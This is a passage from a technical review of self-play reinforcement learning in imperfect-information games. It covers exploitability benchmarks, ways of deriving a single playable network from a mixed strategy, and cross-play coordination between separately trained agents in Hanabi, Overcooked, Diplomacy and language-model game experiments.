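Liar's Dice has no draws, so winnings of 0.49 mean that PPO won about three games in four. The difference between any two of the policy-gradient methods was at most 0.03.

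The best of seven methods can still be far from equilibrium. The next table compares some of the neural methods with solvers that store a separate entry for every information set.

| | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt Dark Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO, median of 50 settings | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| PSRO, 10th percentile of 50 settings | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Magnetic mirror descent, approximate | 0.14 | – | 0.20 |
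| Fictitious play with a table, 512 rounds | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| CFR with a table, 512 rounds | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| Discounted CFR with a table, 512 rounds | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |

The figures for magnetic mirror descent come from a check of the code and are approximate, so the true values may be higher. The formula that Rudolph and colleagues give for their software does not halve the duality gap, so the last three rows may show the whole gap. Either way, a prepared opponent wins at least about 14 points per hundred games of phantom tic-tac-toe against the policy-gradient network, and at most about 0.04 against the best tabular strategy.

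The comparison favors the tabular methods because they visit every information set in every round, which is infeasible in large games. It still shows that the tuned networks were far from equilibrium after 10 million steps. In preliminary experiments, all the algorithms kept improving beyond that point.

### Why earlier tests of policy gradients went badly

PPO was a weak baseline in many earlier papers. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that one reason it did poorly was too small an entropy bonus, which rewards keeping action probabilities spread out and acts much like a pull towards a uniform reference policy. Across their runs, the best average results came with a bonus coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, while seven widely used software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. The successful PPO runs were therefore regularised self-play, so they are not evidence that plain self-play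 approaches equilibrium.

Leal's small games fit this explanation. Multiplicative weights without a pull ended far from equilibrium in four of the six. It reached equilibrium in the other two, but there it started from the uniform mixture, which is already an equilibrium strategy. In Kuhn poker, weakening the fixed pull brought play nearer to the highest-entropy equilibrium until the pull's strength fell below about 0.2, when exploitability rose sharply.

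### How far the benchmark results reach

Rudolph and colleagues say they have not established their hypothesis. Four of their five games are variations on hidden moves on a three-by-three board. They tested one version each of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, although dozens of variants exist. They varied most settings only between an eighth and eight times the default value, so they would have missed good settings outside that range.

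They also expected the rival methods to lose and tuned those methods themselves, and they ask readers to scrutinise this. To check whether PSRO's responses had been too weak, they reran it with up to 20 times as much training for each new response, and its results got worse. But longer training per response means fewer responses within the 10 million steps, so the test doesn't show how PSRO would do with more steps in total.

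Another limit is that Rudolph and colleagues chose the best settings by measuring exact exploitability, which nobody can do in a game as large as Stratego. The benchmark shows that PPO does comparatively well with some settings, and it gives developers a range to start from. It doesn't give them a way to tell whether a particular run in a much larger game has succeeded.

### Noise from future moves

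A policy-gradient learner needs to estimate how much better each action was than its average play. PPO's usual estimator, GAE, adds up the changes in the expected result over the rest of the game. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* points out that hidden information makes GAE noisy even with perfect estimates of the expected result, because players at equilibrium keep randomising. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies puts down heads, and player 2 then chooses by tossing a coin. Heads is worth 0, but GAE gives it 1 or -1, depending on the toss.

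The paper's alternative, VRPO, trains a network to estimate the value of every action in every true game state, which the training program can see but the players can't. It then averages these values, weighted by the probabilities of player 2's choices, which gives 0 in this example. On Liar's Dice and the two abrupt board games, VRPO's exact exploitability was more than 15 percent lower than that of tuned baselines, including PPO and magnetic mirror descent.

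The baselines also did better than in Rudolph and colleagues' experiments. Each method trained on about 4 million complete games. A game on a three-by-three board takes at least five moves, so on the board games the methods had at least twice as much experience as in those experiments. Each method had five runs per game. No theorem guarantees that VRPO converges when neural networks represent the policy.

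### Games in which most plans fail

Even random play quickly reaches the end of a game in the Rudolph benchmark, but in a video game a player may need a long series of correct actions before any strategy succeeds. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) adds this difficulty to small games while keeping exploitability computable. To play rock, for example, a player would have to walk across a grid to the rock square before time runs out. A player who fails forfeits, which is worse than any ordinary loss. The players can't see each other walk, so software can convert a walking policy into probabilities of choosing each move or forfeiting, and then compute exact exploitability in the small game.

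In one version of Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards, the squares are 10 steps away and the player has exactly 10 steps, each with five options. A player moving at random reaches a given square at most about once in 39,000 attempts. Ordinary self-play stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6 points in this version. With 20 steps, exploitability stayed near 6 and the agents learned nothing useful.

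Lanier and colleagues' remedy is to start some training games from positions saved from 1,000 games between players who chose their strategies at random but walked correctly. With these starting positions, exploitability kept falling in both Goofspiel and Kuhn poker, even with 20 steps.

Starting games from saved positions can also change the equilibrium that training finds. Suppose player 1 in rock-paper-scissors chooses a move in secret, and every training game starts just after that choice, with player 1's move drawn from recorded games in which it was rock 50 percent of the time. Player 2 then learns to play paper every time, because player 1's learning cannot change that mixture. In a game that Lanier and colleagues designed to show this effect, exploitability settled above 0.7 when all training games began from saved positions. When half of them began at the normal start, and an extra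 input told the network which kind of start each game had, the agents avoided most of the bias and still learned to walk.

The researchers found little sign of the bias in Kuhn poker and Goofspiel, so it may be uncommon. But they could detect it only because they could compute exploitability. In a large game, a policy with this flaw might do well against its training partners and still lose to a prepared opponent.

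### A reference that follows the learner

A uniform reference creates its own problem in the walking games, because it pulls the player towards every step equally and most sequences of steps end in a forfeit. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a moving average of the agent's past network weights as the reference. As the agent learns to avoid forfeits, the reference gradually stops pulling it towards them.

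The nine test games were rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, Kuhn poker and four-card Goofspiel, each in its ordinary form, with a forfeit option, and with walking. Each result is an average over 24 runs. In the ordinary form of rock-paper-scissors, the moving reference did no better than a uniform reference whose strength declined over time. With only the forfeit option added, the moving reference did better.

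The gap was largest with walking. In rock-paper-scissors, the moving-reference agents converged within 2 million steps. With a uniform pull that weakened at a steady rate, agents learned nothing for about 7 million steps. With the other schedule, they stayed highly exploitable throughout. By the time the pull was weak enough for them to stop forfeiting, it was too weak to keep them mixing, and they settled near a single move.

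The last iterate under the moving reference kept circling close to the equilibrium, and the averaged network was usually less exploitable. Averaging weights also helped in the simulated takeover auctions, but in Savcı's tests on larger payoff tables, a strong pull towards a running average stopped progress early. All nine of Maidment and colleagues' games are small once software removes the walking, so their results don't show which outcome to expect in a game with many real strategic choices.

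### Positions with known answers

In games without hidden information, a solver can work backwards from finished games and label every position as a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. Chess endgame tablebases do this for positions with up to seven pieces, and solvers can do it for the whole of Connect Four. These games have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, so the table shows whether a move keeps the best available result. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) compared Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained by self-play, with endgame tablebases. The program still made mistakes in endgames with only a few pieces, but made fewer when it searched ahead.

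However, an error rate over positions does not measure exploitability. A program that errs in one position in a thousand may lose every game or none, depending on whether its opponent can steer play towards those positions.

Among the benchmark games, Dark Hex comes closest to a solved board game, because the first player can always win without randomising. Rudolph and colleagues give the winning strategy as a list of cells to try in each situation. They checked it against an opponent who moves at random. Such an opponent can play any possible sequence of moves, so a strategy that never loses to it can't lose to anyone.

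This makes exploitability in Dark Hex easy to interpret. The second player loses to the winning strategy whatever they do, so exploitability depends only on how the trained agent plays first. An exploitability of 1 means that a prepared opponent beats the agent every time, even when the agent plays first and could always have won. Several PSRO settings found a perfect strategy in some runs but not in others. At least half of the 50 settings in the initial search scored 1.

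## A mixed strategy and the single network that is released

The first player in Dark Hex can win without randomising, but a good poker or Stratego player has to randomise. The convergence proofs for average play and for populations apply to a mixture that assigns a probability to each of many complete strategies. Developers usually release a single network, and whether the guarantee still holds for that network depends on how they derive it from the mixture.

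A network randomises one decision at a time. It gives each legal action a score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. The program then draws an action according to those probabilities. Game theorists call this a behaviour strategy. A mixed strategy randomises only once, by drawing a complete plan before the game starts.

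### When one network can equal a mixture

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that in games of perfect recall, where players never forget what they have seen or done, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. The two strategies give each possible ending the same probability, whatever the opponents do. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) states that this equivalence holds if and only if the game has perfect recall.

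At each information set, the behaviour strategy plays each action with a probability equal to the share of plans in the mixture that choose it, counting only plans whose own choices could lead there and weighting them by their probabilities. With perfect recall, only one sequence of the player's own choices leads to any information set. The probability that a randomly drawn plan contains that sequence is the product of the probabilities of each choice given the earlier ones. The behaviour strategy uses these same conditional probabilities, so it produces each sequence with the same probability as the mixture. The opponent's choices and chance affect both strategies equally, so their exploitability is the same.

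### What a short memory costs

Suppose player 1 secretly chooses left or right, and later does so again. Player 2 guesses a side without seeing either choice. Player 1 wins 1 point if the two choices match and player 2 guessed the other side, and otherwise loses 1 point.

If player 1 can remember its first choice, it can make that choice by tossing a coin and then make the same choice again. Player 2 guesses wrong half the time, so player 1's average payoff is 0, the best it can guarantee.

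Now suppose player 1 is a network whose input at the second choice does not include the first. If it chooses left with probability p the first time and q the second, both choices are left with probability pq and both are right with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Player 2 guesses the more likely side, so player 1 wins with the smaller of these probabilities, which is at most 1/4. The best such network therefore loses 0.5 points a game on average.

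Choosing at random between two networks without memory can do better than using one. If one always names left and the other always names right, drawing one for each game brings the average back to 0, because the draw links the two choices. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) uses a one-player tree to show that Kuhn's equivalence fails without perfect recall.

A bluff in Stratego also has to stay consistent over many moves. DeepNash's input contains the last 40 moves and a summary of what the rules reveal about each piece, and Perolat and colleagues found in games against people that this sometimes wasn't enough. They added a rule that draws conclusions from attacks a player passed up. For example, if a hidden piece could have attacked a known Marshal and didn't, the program rules out the Spy. The rule is sometimes wrong, even in self-play, but it seemed to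 help, mainly by tracking what opponents could infer about DeepNash's own pieces, which prevented some inconsistent bluffs.

### Turning a mixture into something playable

The most direct method is to draw one saved strategy for each game, which requires storing them all. Drawing a new one at each move would give the plain average of the probabilities, which lost 1/9 of a point per game in the two-step version of rock-paper-scissors.

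Another method trains a second network to imitate the average. In neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), one network trains to beat the opponent's average strategy, while another learns to copy the average of the first's past strategies. Deep CFR, a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation, also trains a network on recorded examples to approximate its average strategy.

Recorded games can give the imitating network the right weights automatically, because a strategy that reaches a decision three times as often also leaves three times as many records of it. But the records must cover all past strategies equally. If the memory discards old games, the network learns an average of recent play only.

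The imitation is never exact, and Perolat and colleagues call the approximation error-prone. Suppose that at every decision, 1 percent of the network's probability would have to move to other actions to match the true average. In a game with 20 decisions per player, these errors would change play in at most 20 percent of games. With payoffs between -1 and 1, exploitability could rise by up to 0.4. The actual increase may be much smaller, but an opponent can steer play towards positions that were rare in the records, where the imitation is likely to be worst.

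Developers can distil a population into one network in the same way. They draw a member for each game according to the meta-strategy, record its decisions, and train a network to reproduce them. Distilling an equal mixture of always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors gives a network that plays each move a third of the time and has an exploitability of 0.

Distillation also copies the mixture's weaknesses. Suppose the same three members play four rounds per game and each repeats its own move in every round. A network whose input includes its own earlier moves learns to choose the first move at random and then repeat it, so an opponent who sees the first round can win the other three.

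The simplest option is to release the last iterate, but theorems about averages don't cover it. Leal notes that CFR, CFR+ and fictitious play are normally used with a time average, while R-NaD and magnetic mirror descent pull the strategy towards a reference to make the final strategy usable.

In language-model training, the theory may not cover the model that developers use. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, treat one form of fine-tuning as a game between a model and a reward function that learns to score expert answers above the model's. They prove that the duality gap of the two players' averages over K rounds shrinks as 1/√K, but their algorithm returns the model from the last round, a mismatch they acknowledge. Their main experiments lasted three rounds.

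### Averaging weights is not averaging strategies

Some developers average the weights of recent networks and release the result. This takes very little computation, but it doesn't give the average strategy. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors networks each consist of just three scores, so averaging their weights means averaging their scores.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
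| Network 1 | 9/15 | 5/15 | 1/15 | 0.53 |
| Network 2 | 1/15 | 5/15 | 9/15 | 0.27 |
| Average of the strategies | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average of the weights | 3/11 | 5/11 | 3/11 | 0.18 |

Averaging the two networks' scores gives the geometric mean of their probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Here the geometric means are in the ratio 3 to 5 to 3, so the averaged network plays too much paper, but it is still less exploitable than either original.

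Averaging the weights of two networks with more than one layer can produce a network that plays like neither of them. Suppose rock's score is the product of two weights and the other scores are 0. A network with weights 2 and 2 and a network with weights -2 and -2 both give rock a score of 4, so both play rock about 96 percent of the time. Their averaged weights are 0 and 0, so the averaged network plays rock a third of the time.

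Networks from nearby steps of one training run usually have similar weights, so the difference is much smaller. How far back the average reaches then matters. A common method is an exponential moving average, which at each step keeps 99.9 percent of the old average and adds 0.1 percent of the new weights. If play circles the equilibrium once every 63 steps, as in the xy game, the average stays about 1 percent of the circle's radius from the centre. If each circle takes 10,000 steps, the average also circles, at about 85 percent of the radius.

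### The Generals.io comparison

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players spread armies across a grid, see only the area around their own cells, and try to capture each other's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained agents with PPO and an entropy bonus, always playing against the current network. In three runs of 39,000 iterations, they compared the moving average of the weights with the last iterate from the same point in training. The two played each other in 500 games every 1,000 iterations, half in each seat.

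The averaged network was weaker at first because the untrained initial weights still made up 37 percent of the average after 1,000 iterations. From iteration 4,000 it was ahead at every comparison in every run, by 65 Elo points on average, or about 59 percent of games won. By iteration 39,000 the lead had narrowed to 32 points, or about 55 percent of games won.

With a win worth 1 and a loss -1, the last iterate lost about 0.09 points a game to the averaged network at the end of training, so the last iterate's exploitability was at least about 0.09. The matches don't show how exploitable the averaged network was, because a strategy can beat another and still be more exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper beats a mixture of 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors by 0.25 points a game, although its exploitability is 1 and the mixture's is only 0.25.

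Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out abrupt changes and keeps useful responses to opponents that the current network no longer meets. The second explanation resembles the reason time averages work in theory, but they didn't test the two separately. Weight averaging halved measured exploitability in the simulated takeover auctions from the first section, a much smaller game.

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for Ataraxos, their Stratego program. Over three training runs, the moving average did at least as well as the current network against a fixed opponent, and its results varied less between runs.

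### Greedy play and cut-offs

Developers can also change a strategy after training, for example by having the program always take the network's most likely action. This can remove all the protection of a mixed equilibrium. In matching pennies, a network that plays heads 51 percent of the time has an exploitability of 0.02. If the program always takes the most likely action, it plays heads every time and its exploitability rises to 1.

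Tests against the original strategy can miss this. All the actions in an equilibrium mixture earn the same against an equilibrium opponent, so the greedy version breaks even with the original. Weak opponents don't reveal it either. Straka and colleagues measured progress during training by having the network play greedily against a random opponent, which can't exploit predictable play.

Removing very unlikely actions can be sensible, because softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly 0. A network with a 0.1 percent chance of blundering on each turn blunders at least once in 63 percent of games in which it takes 1,000 turns. Stratego games can last 2,000 moves in total, and Perolat and colleagues point out that an opponent could make waiting moves until DeepNash blundered.

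DeepNash therefore drops actions with probabilities below 3 percent. It then takes the rest from most to least likely, rounding each probability up to the next multiple of 1/16 until the total reaches 1. When it places its pieces at the start, it uses multiples of 1/32 instead. DeepNash also used a cut-off and rounding in the last part of training so that learning could adjust to them.

Rounding can itself make a strategy exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, rounding equal thirds to sixteenths in this way gives probabilities of 6/16, 6/16 and 4/16, which raises exploitability from 0 to 0.125. Rounding to thirty-seconds raises it to only about 0.03.

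A cut-off can also remove a rare action that the equilibrium depends on. Suppose a train ticket costs 1, a passenger caught without one pays a fine of 49, and a passenger checked with a ticket gets the fare back. In equilibrium, the inspector checks 2 percent of the time and collects 0.98 on average whether or not the passenger buys a ticket. A 3 percent cut-off would end all checks, and the inspector would collect nothing from a passenger who stopped buying tickets. The cut-off would also stop the passenger from travelling without a ticket, which happens 2 percent of the time in equilibrium, but that would raise the passenger's worst-case cost only from 0.98 to 1.

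DeepNash also filters out moves that a two-step lookahead identifies as mistakes even under favourable assumptions about the opponent's hidden pieces. The filter affected fewer than 1.5 percent of its turns in games against people. It made no significant difference when DeepNash played a version of itself without it, so the evidence for the filter comes from mistakes observed in human games.

### Search at play time

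Ataraxos searches before every move to update its strategy. A second network generates possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces, based on how pieces behave in self-play. From each resulting position, the program tries candidate moves, plays on for up to 40 moves with its own network on both sides, and averages the predicted results. It then applies one step of magnetic mirror descent to the current decision and draws its move from the updated probabilities.

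Search raised the program's rating from 2095 to 2218 Elo. When Sokota and colleagues removed the pull towards the network's original probabilities, the rating fell to 1733, well below the rating without search. They attribute the drop to overfitting, with the search exploiting quirks of its own network that other opponents didn't share.

Search can make a mixed strategy easier to exploit, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose a network plays 34 percent rock and 33 percent each of paper and scissors. If a win is worth 1, paper earns an average of 0.01 against a copy of the network, and scissors earns -0.01. With Ataraxos's settings, one search update raises paper to about 49 percent and exploitability from 0.01 to 0.17. Without the pull towards the network's original strategy, the update raises paper above 99 percent. Search helps when the differences in estimated value between moves come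 from real mistakes by the network, but here they come from a harmless imbalance.

Earlier poker programs used search methods that account for every hand a player could hold. According to Sokota and colleagues, these methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, while Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces.

### Fixed probabilities and predictable moves

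A released network has fixed probabilities, and an opponent who plays it often enough can estimate them. This doesn't matter if the network plays an equilibrium strategy, because the minimax guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows the whole strategy. But the opponent must not be able to predict the next move. A program that plays rock, paper and scissors in a repeating order uses each move a third of the time, but it loses every game to an opponent who notices the pattern. A program that restarts its random number generator from the same seed before each game has the same problem.

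An agent can vary its play without playing an equilibrium. DeepNash can generate billions of starting arrangements, which makes patterns hard for people to find, but this doesn't show that it uses them in the proportions an equilibrium requires.

Players don't need to randomise their moves in chess, Go or backgammon, where they take turns and nothing about the position is hidden. The value of randomising between several moves is the average of their values, so the best single move is at least as good. Choosing such a move in every position, working backwards from the end of the game, gives a pure equilibrium. Always taking the network's most likely move doesn't weaken play if that move is the best one. If it is a mistake, a program without randomness repeats it, and an opponent who finds a winning line can play it again in every game.

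## Cross-play between separately trained agents

Agents from separate training runs can fail to coordinate because each run may settle on a different convention. Researchers test for this with cross-play. They run the same training program several times, usually changing only the random seed, and then pair agents from different runs.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the formula for two players who share one payoff. Let J(a, b) be the team's average payoff when agent a takes the first seat and agent b the second, and let a₁ and b₁ be the agents from run 1 and a₂ and b₂ those from run 2. The cross-play score of the two runs is

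XP(1, 2) = [J(a₁, b₂) + J(a₂, b₁)] / 2

The results from several runs fill a square table. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, from agents trained in the same run, and the other cells hold the cross-play scores, from agents trained in different runs. The gap between the two averages measures how much an agent's score depends on playing with its training partner.

### The lever game

The standard example comes from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020). Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they earn what it pays, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9.

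Both players pulling the same lever is an equilibrium, whichever of the ten levers it is. Self-play optimises for the highest score, so it ends on one of the nine levers with a payoff of 1, and nothing in the game favours one of these over the others. Agents from two separate runs therefore choose the same lever about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average, although each scores 1 with its own training partner.

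Now suppose the players can't tell the nine levers apart. All a player can choose is the probability p of pulling the 0.9 lever, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine. Two players who do this earn on average

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

If two strangers each pull the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise choose among the other nine at random, their expected payoff is 0.11 at p = 0, 0.9 at p = 1, and lower than 0.9 everywhere in between. Their best plan is to pull the 0.9 lever, which successful self-play never picks.

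The argument doesn't depend on exact ties. Tewolde and colleagues discuss a version with three colours worth 12 points each and red worth 10. If the three colours were instead worth 11.9, 12 and 12.1, two players who knew this precisely could both pick the one worth 12.1. But Tewolde and colleagues cite Eric van Damme's argument that even slight uncertainty about the payoffs may be reason enough for both to pick red.

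### Other-Play

Other-Play, proposed by Hu and colleagues, trains an agent with a partner whose labels are shuffled at random using the game's symmetries. In the lever game, an agent that always pulls lever 3 is paired with a partner who is equally likely to pull any of the nine levers that pay 1, so it earns 0.11 on average. No symmetry swaps the 0.9 lever with another, so an agent that pulls it has a partner who does the same, and earns 0.9.

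The shuffled partner is a good substitute for a separately trained agent. Relabelling both players in the same way does not change their score, so shuffling one player's labels has the same average effect as shuffling each player's labels independently. The training score therefore equals the average score of two agents that each broke the symmetries independently at random.

Hu and colleagues call the general problem zero-shot coordination. Several designers agree on a learning rule, train their agents separately, and then pair them with no chance to practise together. They prove that if labels carry no information, no designer can gain by switching from the learning rule Other-Play when the others use it, and no other rule with this property earns more.

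The theorem is about the best strategy under the shuffled score, which training may not find. Pulling the 0.9 lever is the better reply only if the partner pulls it more than about 11 percent of the time. A partner who pulls all ten levers equally often pulls it 10 percent of the time, so if training starts there, exact payoffs would push a learner towards the nine equal levers. Hu and colleagues' agents nevertheless ended on the 0.9 lever.

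### Hanabi

The main test of cross-play is Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players who see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player gives a teammate a hint about the colour or rank of some cards, discards a card, or tries to play one. The team scores up to 25 points by building five coloured stacks in ascending order, and the game ends early after three wrong plays.

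Hints are limited, so self-play agents learn to use them to convey extra meaning. In one pair of agents from different training runs, one used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play, AUX, or both to a method called SAD. AUX is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable. The researchers trained twelve two-player agents per method, using four network designs with three seeds each, and paired all the agents within each method.

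| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, so they give no hint of how differently the four methods do with strangers.

To apply Other-Play, the software shuffled the card colours separately for each agent in every training game, so agents could no longer agree on a special meaning for, say, red. They could still agree that a hint about any colour means "play your fifth card", because shuffling the colours doesn't affect this rule. One of the worst partners trained with Other-Play had learned this convention. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) also note in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that Other-Play requires designers to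 know the symmetries in advance, and that a game can have several best Other-Play strategies that don't work together.

Population training also did not produce high cross-play scores when Hu and colleagues tried it in Hanabi. They point out that it must also fail in the lever game, because agents who train together can agree on one of the levers that pay 1.

Twenty members of a board game club also played with two agents, one trained with Other-Play and AUX and the other by self-play. Each deck was played twice, once with each agent, by different people. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, so its good cross-play score did not carry over to people. An older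 hand-written program had averaged about 15 points with human partners, close to the Other-Play agent's result.

### Spreading out the probabilities

Forkel and colleagues found that agents trained with ordinary PPO can do nearly as well with separately trained partners as with their own training partners if the entropy bonus, which rewards spreading out action probabilities, is large enough. After training, each agent always takes its most likely action. An opponent in matching pennies could exploit this predictability to win every round, but a cooperative game has no opponent.

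The table gives their Hanabi scores for one network design, with four or five runs per setting. In cross-play, each player came from a different run. The larger bonus coefficient was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | Self-play, bonus 0.01 | Cross-play, bonus 0.01 | Self-play, larger bonus | Cross-play, larger bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
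| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

For every number of players, the agents with the higher self-play score played worse with separately trained partners. Another network design raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59. With two players, the method beat the previous best cross-play score of 24.30, which came from an algorithm designed specifically for play with separately trained partners.

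Forkel and colleagues prove that with a large enough entropy bonus, training leads to the same strategy from every starting point, and that this strategy treats symmetric actions alike. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps, exact gradients and a policy table with a separate entry for every situation. They withdrew an earlier claim about steps of ordinary size after finding a mistake in its proof.

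The one strategy that training finds isn't always a good one. In one example, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which, scoring 10 points if he is right and -10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, or give up 3 points to show Bob the animal. Either player can end the game and earn 1 point. Self-play agents learn to signal the animal with the light and earn 10 points, but agents from two runs that learned opposite codes score -10 when paired. Agents that haven't trained together do best if Alice shows Bob the animal, which earns 7 points, and training with a large bonus finds this strategy.

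Showing Bob the animal would still earn 2 points after an 8-point penalty, but training with a large bonus makes Alice stop the game for 1 point instead. She does this because Bob's choices are so random during training that she can't count on him to name the animal even after he sees it.

The method fails in a similar way in the lever game. With a very large bonus, both players pull all ten levers almost equally often. With such a partner, each of the nine equal levers earns about 0.10 and the 0.9 lever about 0.09. The nine equal levers are therefore tied as the most likely action, and separately trained agents that pick among them earn 0.11 on average.

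Hanabi may suit the method better because a hint that simply states a fact about a card is useful to almost any partner. In Yokai, a newer game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap only with a bonus so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

### Different code and record scores

Agents from separate runs of one program share all of its code, but independently developed agents would not. Wolski and colleagues tested whether sharing code matters by training agents with Other-Play in Yokai, using 22 versions of the training software that differed in details such as network design, learning-rate schedule and weight initialisation. They trained eight agents per version and discarded the 11 versions whose self-play scores were too low.

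Pairs from the same version averaged 4.89 points and pairs from different versions 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. So changing the seed was a reasonable substitute for changing the code here. But the same team wrote all the versions, and the test covered only one game and one coordination method. It did not include human partners or partners trained with a different method.

The highest reported Hanabi scores come from teams in which every player is the same program. Sokota and colleagues report that a Hanabi version of Ataraxos, the 2026 Stratego program, averaged 24.65, 24.86, 24.85 and 24.41 with two, three, four and five players. Almost 90 percent of its three-player games were perfect. Scores rose as more of the players used search, which predicts the other players' moves with the program's own network. Those predictions would be less accurate with a partner that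 used different conventions.

### Overcooked and human partners

In a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks carry onions to pots and deliver soup for a shared score. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with people. They then trained an agent with a model that imitated recorded human play, and this agent worked better with real people.

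Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent to cooperate with people without using recordings of human play. Their method, fictitious co-play, first trains a pool of self-play agents from different random seeds and saves copies of each from the start, middle and end of training. It then trains a new agent to work with all of these frozen copies, some of which are clumsy or have unusual habits. The new agent scored higher with people than agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model of human play, and people preferred it as a partner.

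An agent trained with fictitious co-play would not learn to pull the lever that pays 0.9, because its fully trained partners would all pull levers that pay 1 and it would learn to pull one of those instead. The method probably works in Overcooked because a cook can watch where its partner is going and adjust, while in the lever game each player chooses once without seeing the other's choice.

Forkel and colleagues also tested larger entropy bonuses in Overcooked. In some kitchens, cross-play scores kept improving as the coefficient rose to 0.5, while earlier studies had used at most 0.1. All the partners were trained agents, so it isn't known whether the larger bonus helps agents play with people.

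### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, but each needs help from others. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA, by self-play alone, to play the version where players can't talk to one another. They also trained it on a two-player, zero-sum version.

In two-player Diplomacy, DORA reached a superhuman level. In the seven-player game, a single DORA scored less than an equal share against six agents that had learned from human games. A single human-trained agent also did badly against six copies of DORA, though it should have done well if DORA were simply the weaker player. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of agent had settled on different equilibria, and that a lone player who follows the habits of one does badly in the other.

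*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) used self-play regularised toward a policy that imitates human players. Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people, and both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games.

Such a reference can choose between equilibria if training pulls the agents towards it strongly enough to rule out the conventions that people don't use. Suppose two drivers earn 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, and human drivers keep left 90 percent of the time. If training pulls both agents towards this habit with strength 0.5, the only resting point is where each keeps left about 98 percent of the time. With a strength of 0.1, the reward for matching outweighs the pull, so there is also a stable resting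 point where both almost always keep right.

### Language models and seats

Language models bring habits to a game from general training, not from self-play at that game. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, paired four open models from the Llama and Qwen families in all 12 ordered pairings, for 50 rounds per game. One of the games was the battle of the sexes, in which player A prefers the opera and player B prefers football. Each model saw the payoffs from its own side.

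When the models had to answer with a single word, 11 of the 12 pairings met mostly or entirely at the opera, whichever model sat in seat A. The seat may have determined which equilibrium the pair reached, but the prompts also listed the opera first. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos warn that their test can't separate a preference for seat A from a preference for the first option. Reversing the order of the options would separate the two.

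Either way, the models coordinated without joint training because the prompt gave them a shared clue. Other-Play is designed to ignore such clues. In the lever game, two agents that both picked the first lever on the list would earn 1 every time, but only if they saw the levers in the same order.

Whether a model was player A or player B also mattered in matching pennies. When two of the three larger models played each other, each chose heads and tails about equally often, as equilibrium requires, but they alternated in step, and player A finished up to 64 points ahead after 50 rounds, out of a possible 100. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, player B came out ahead in 11 of the 12 pairings.

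### Each run at equilibrium, but not the pair

When two runs of the lever game end on different levers, the agents within each run are at an equilibrium with each other. If one agent from each run is paired together, they are not at an equilibrium, because either would gain by switching to the other's lever. A low cross-play score in such a game therefore doesn't show that training failed to find an equilibrium.

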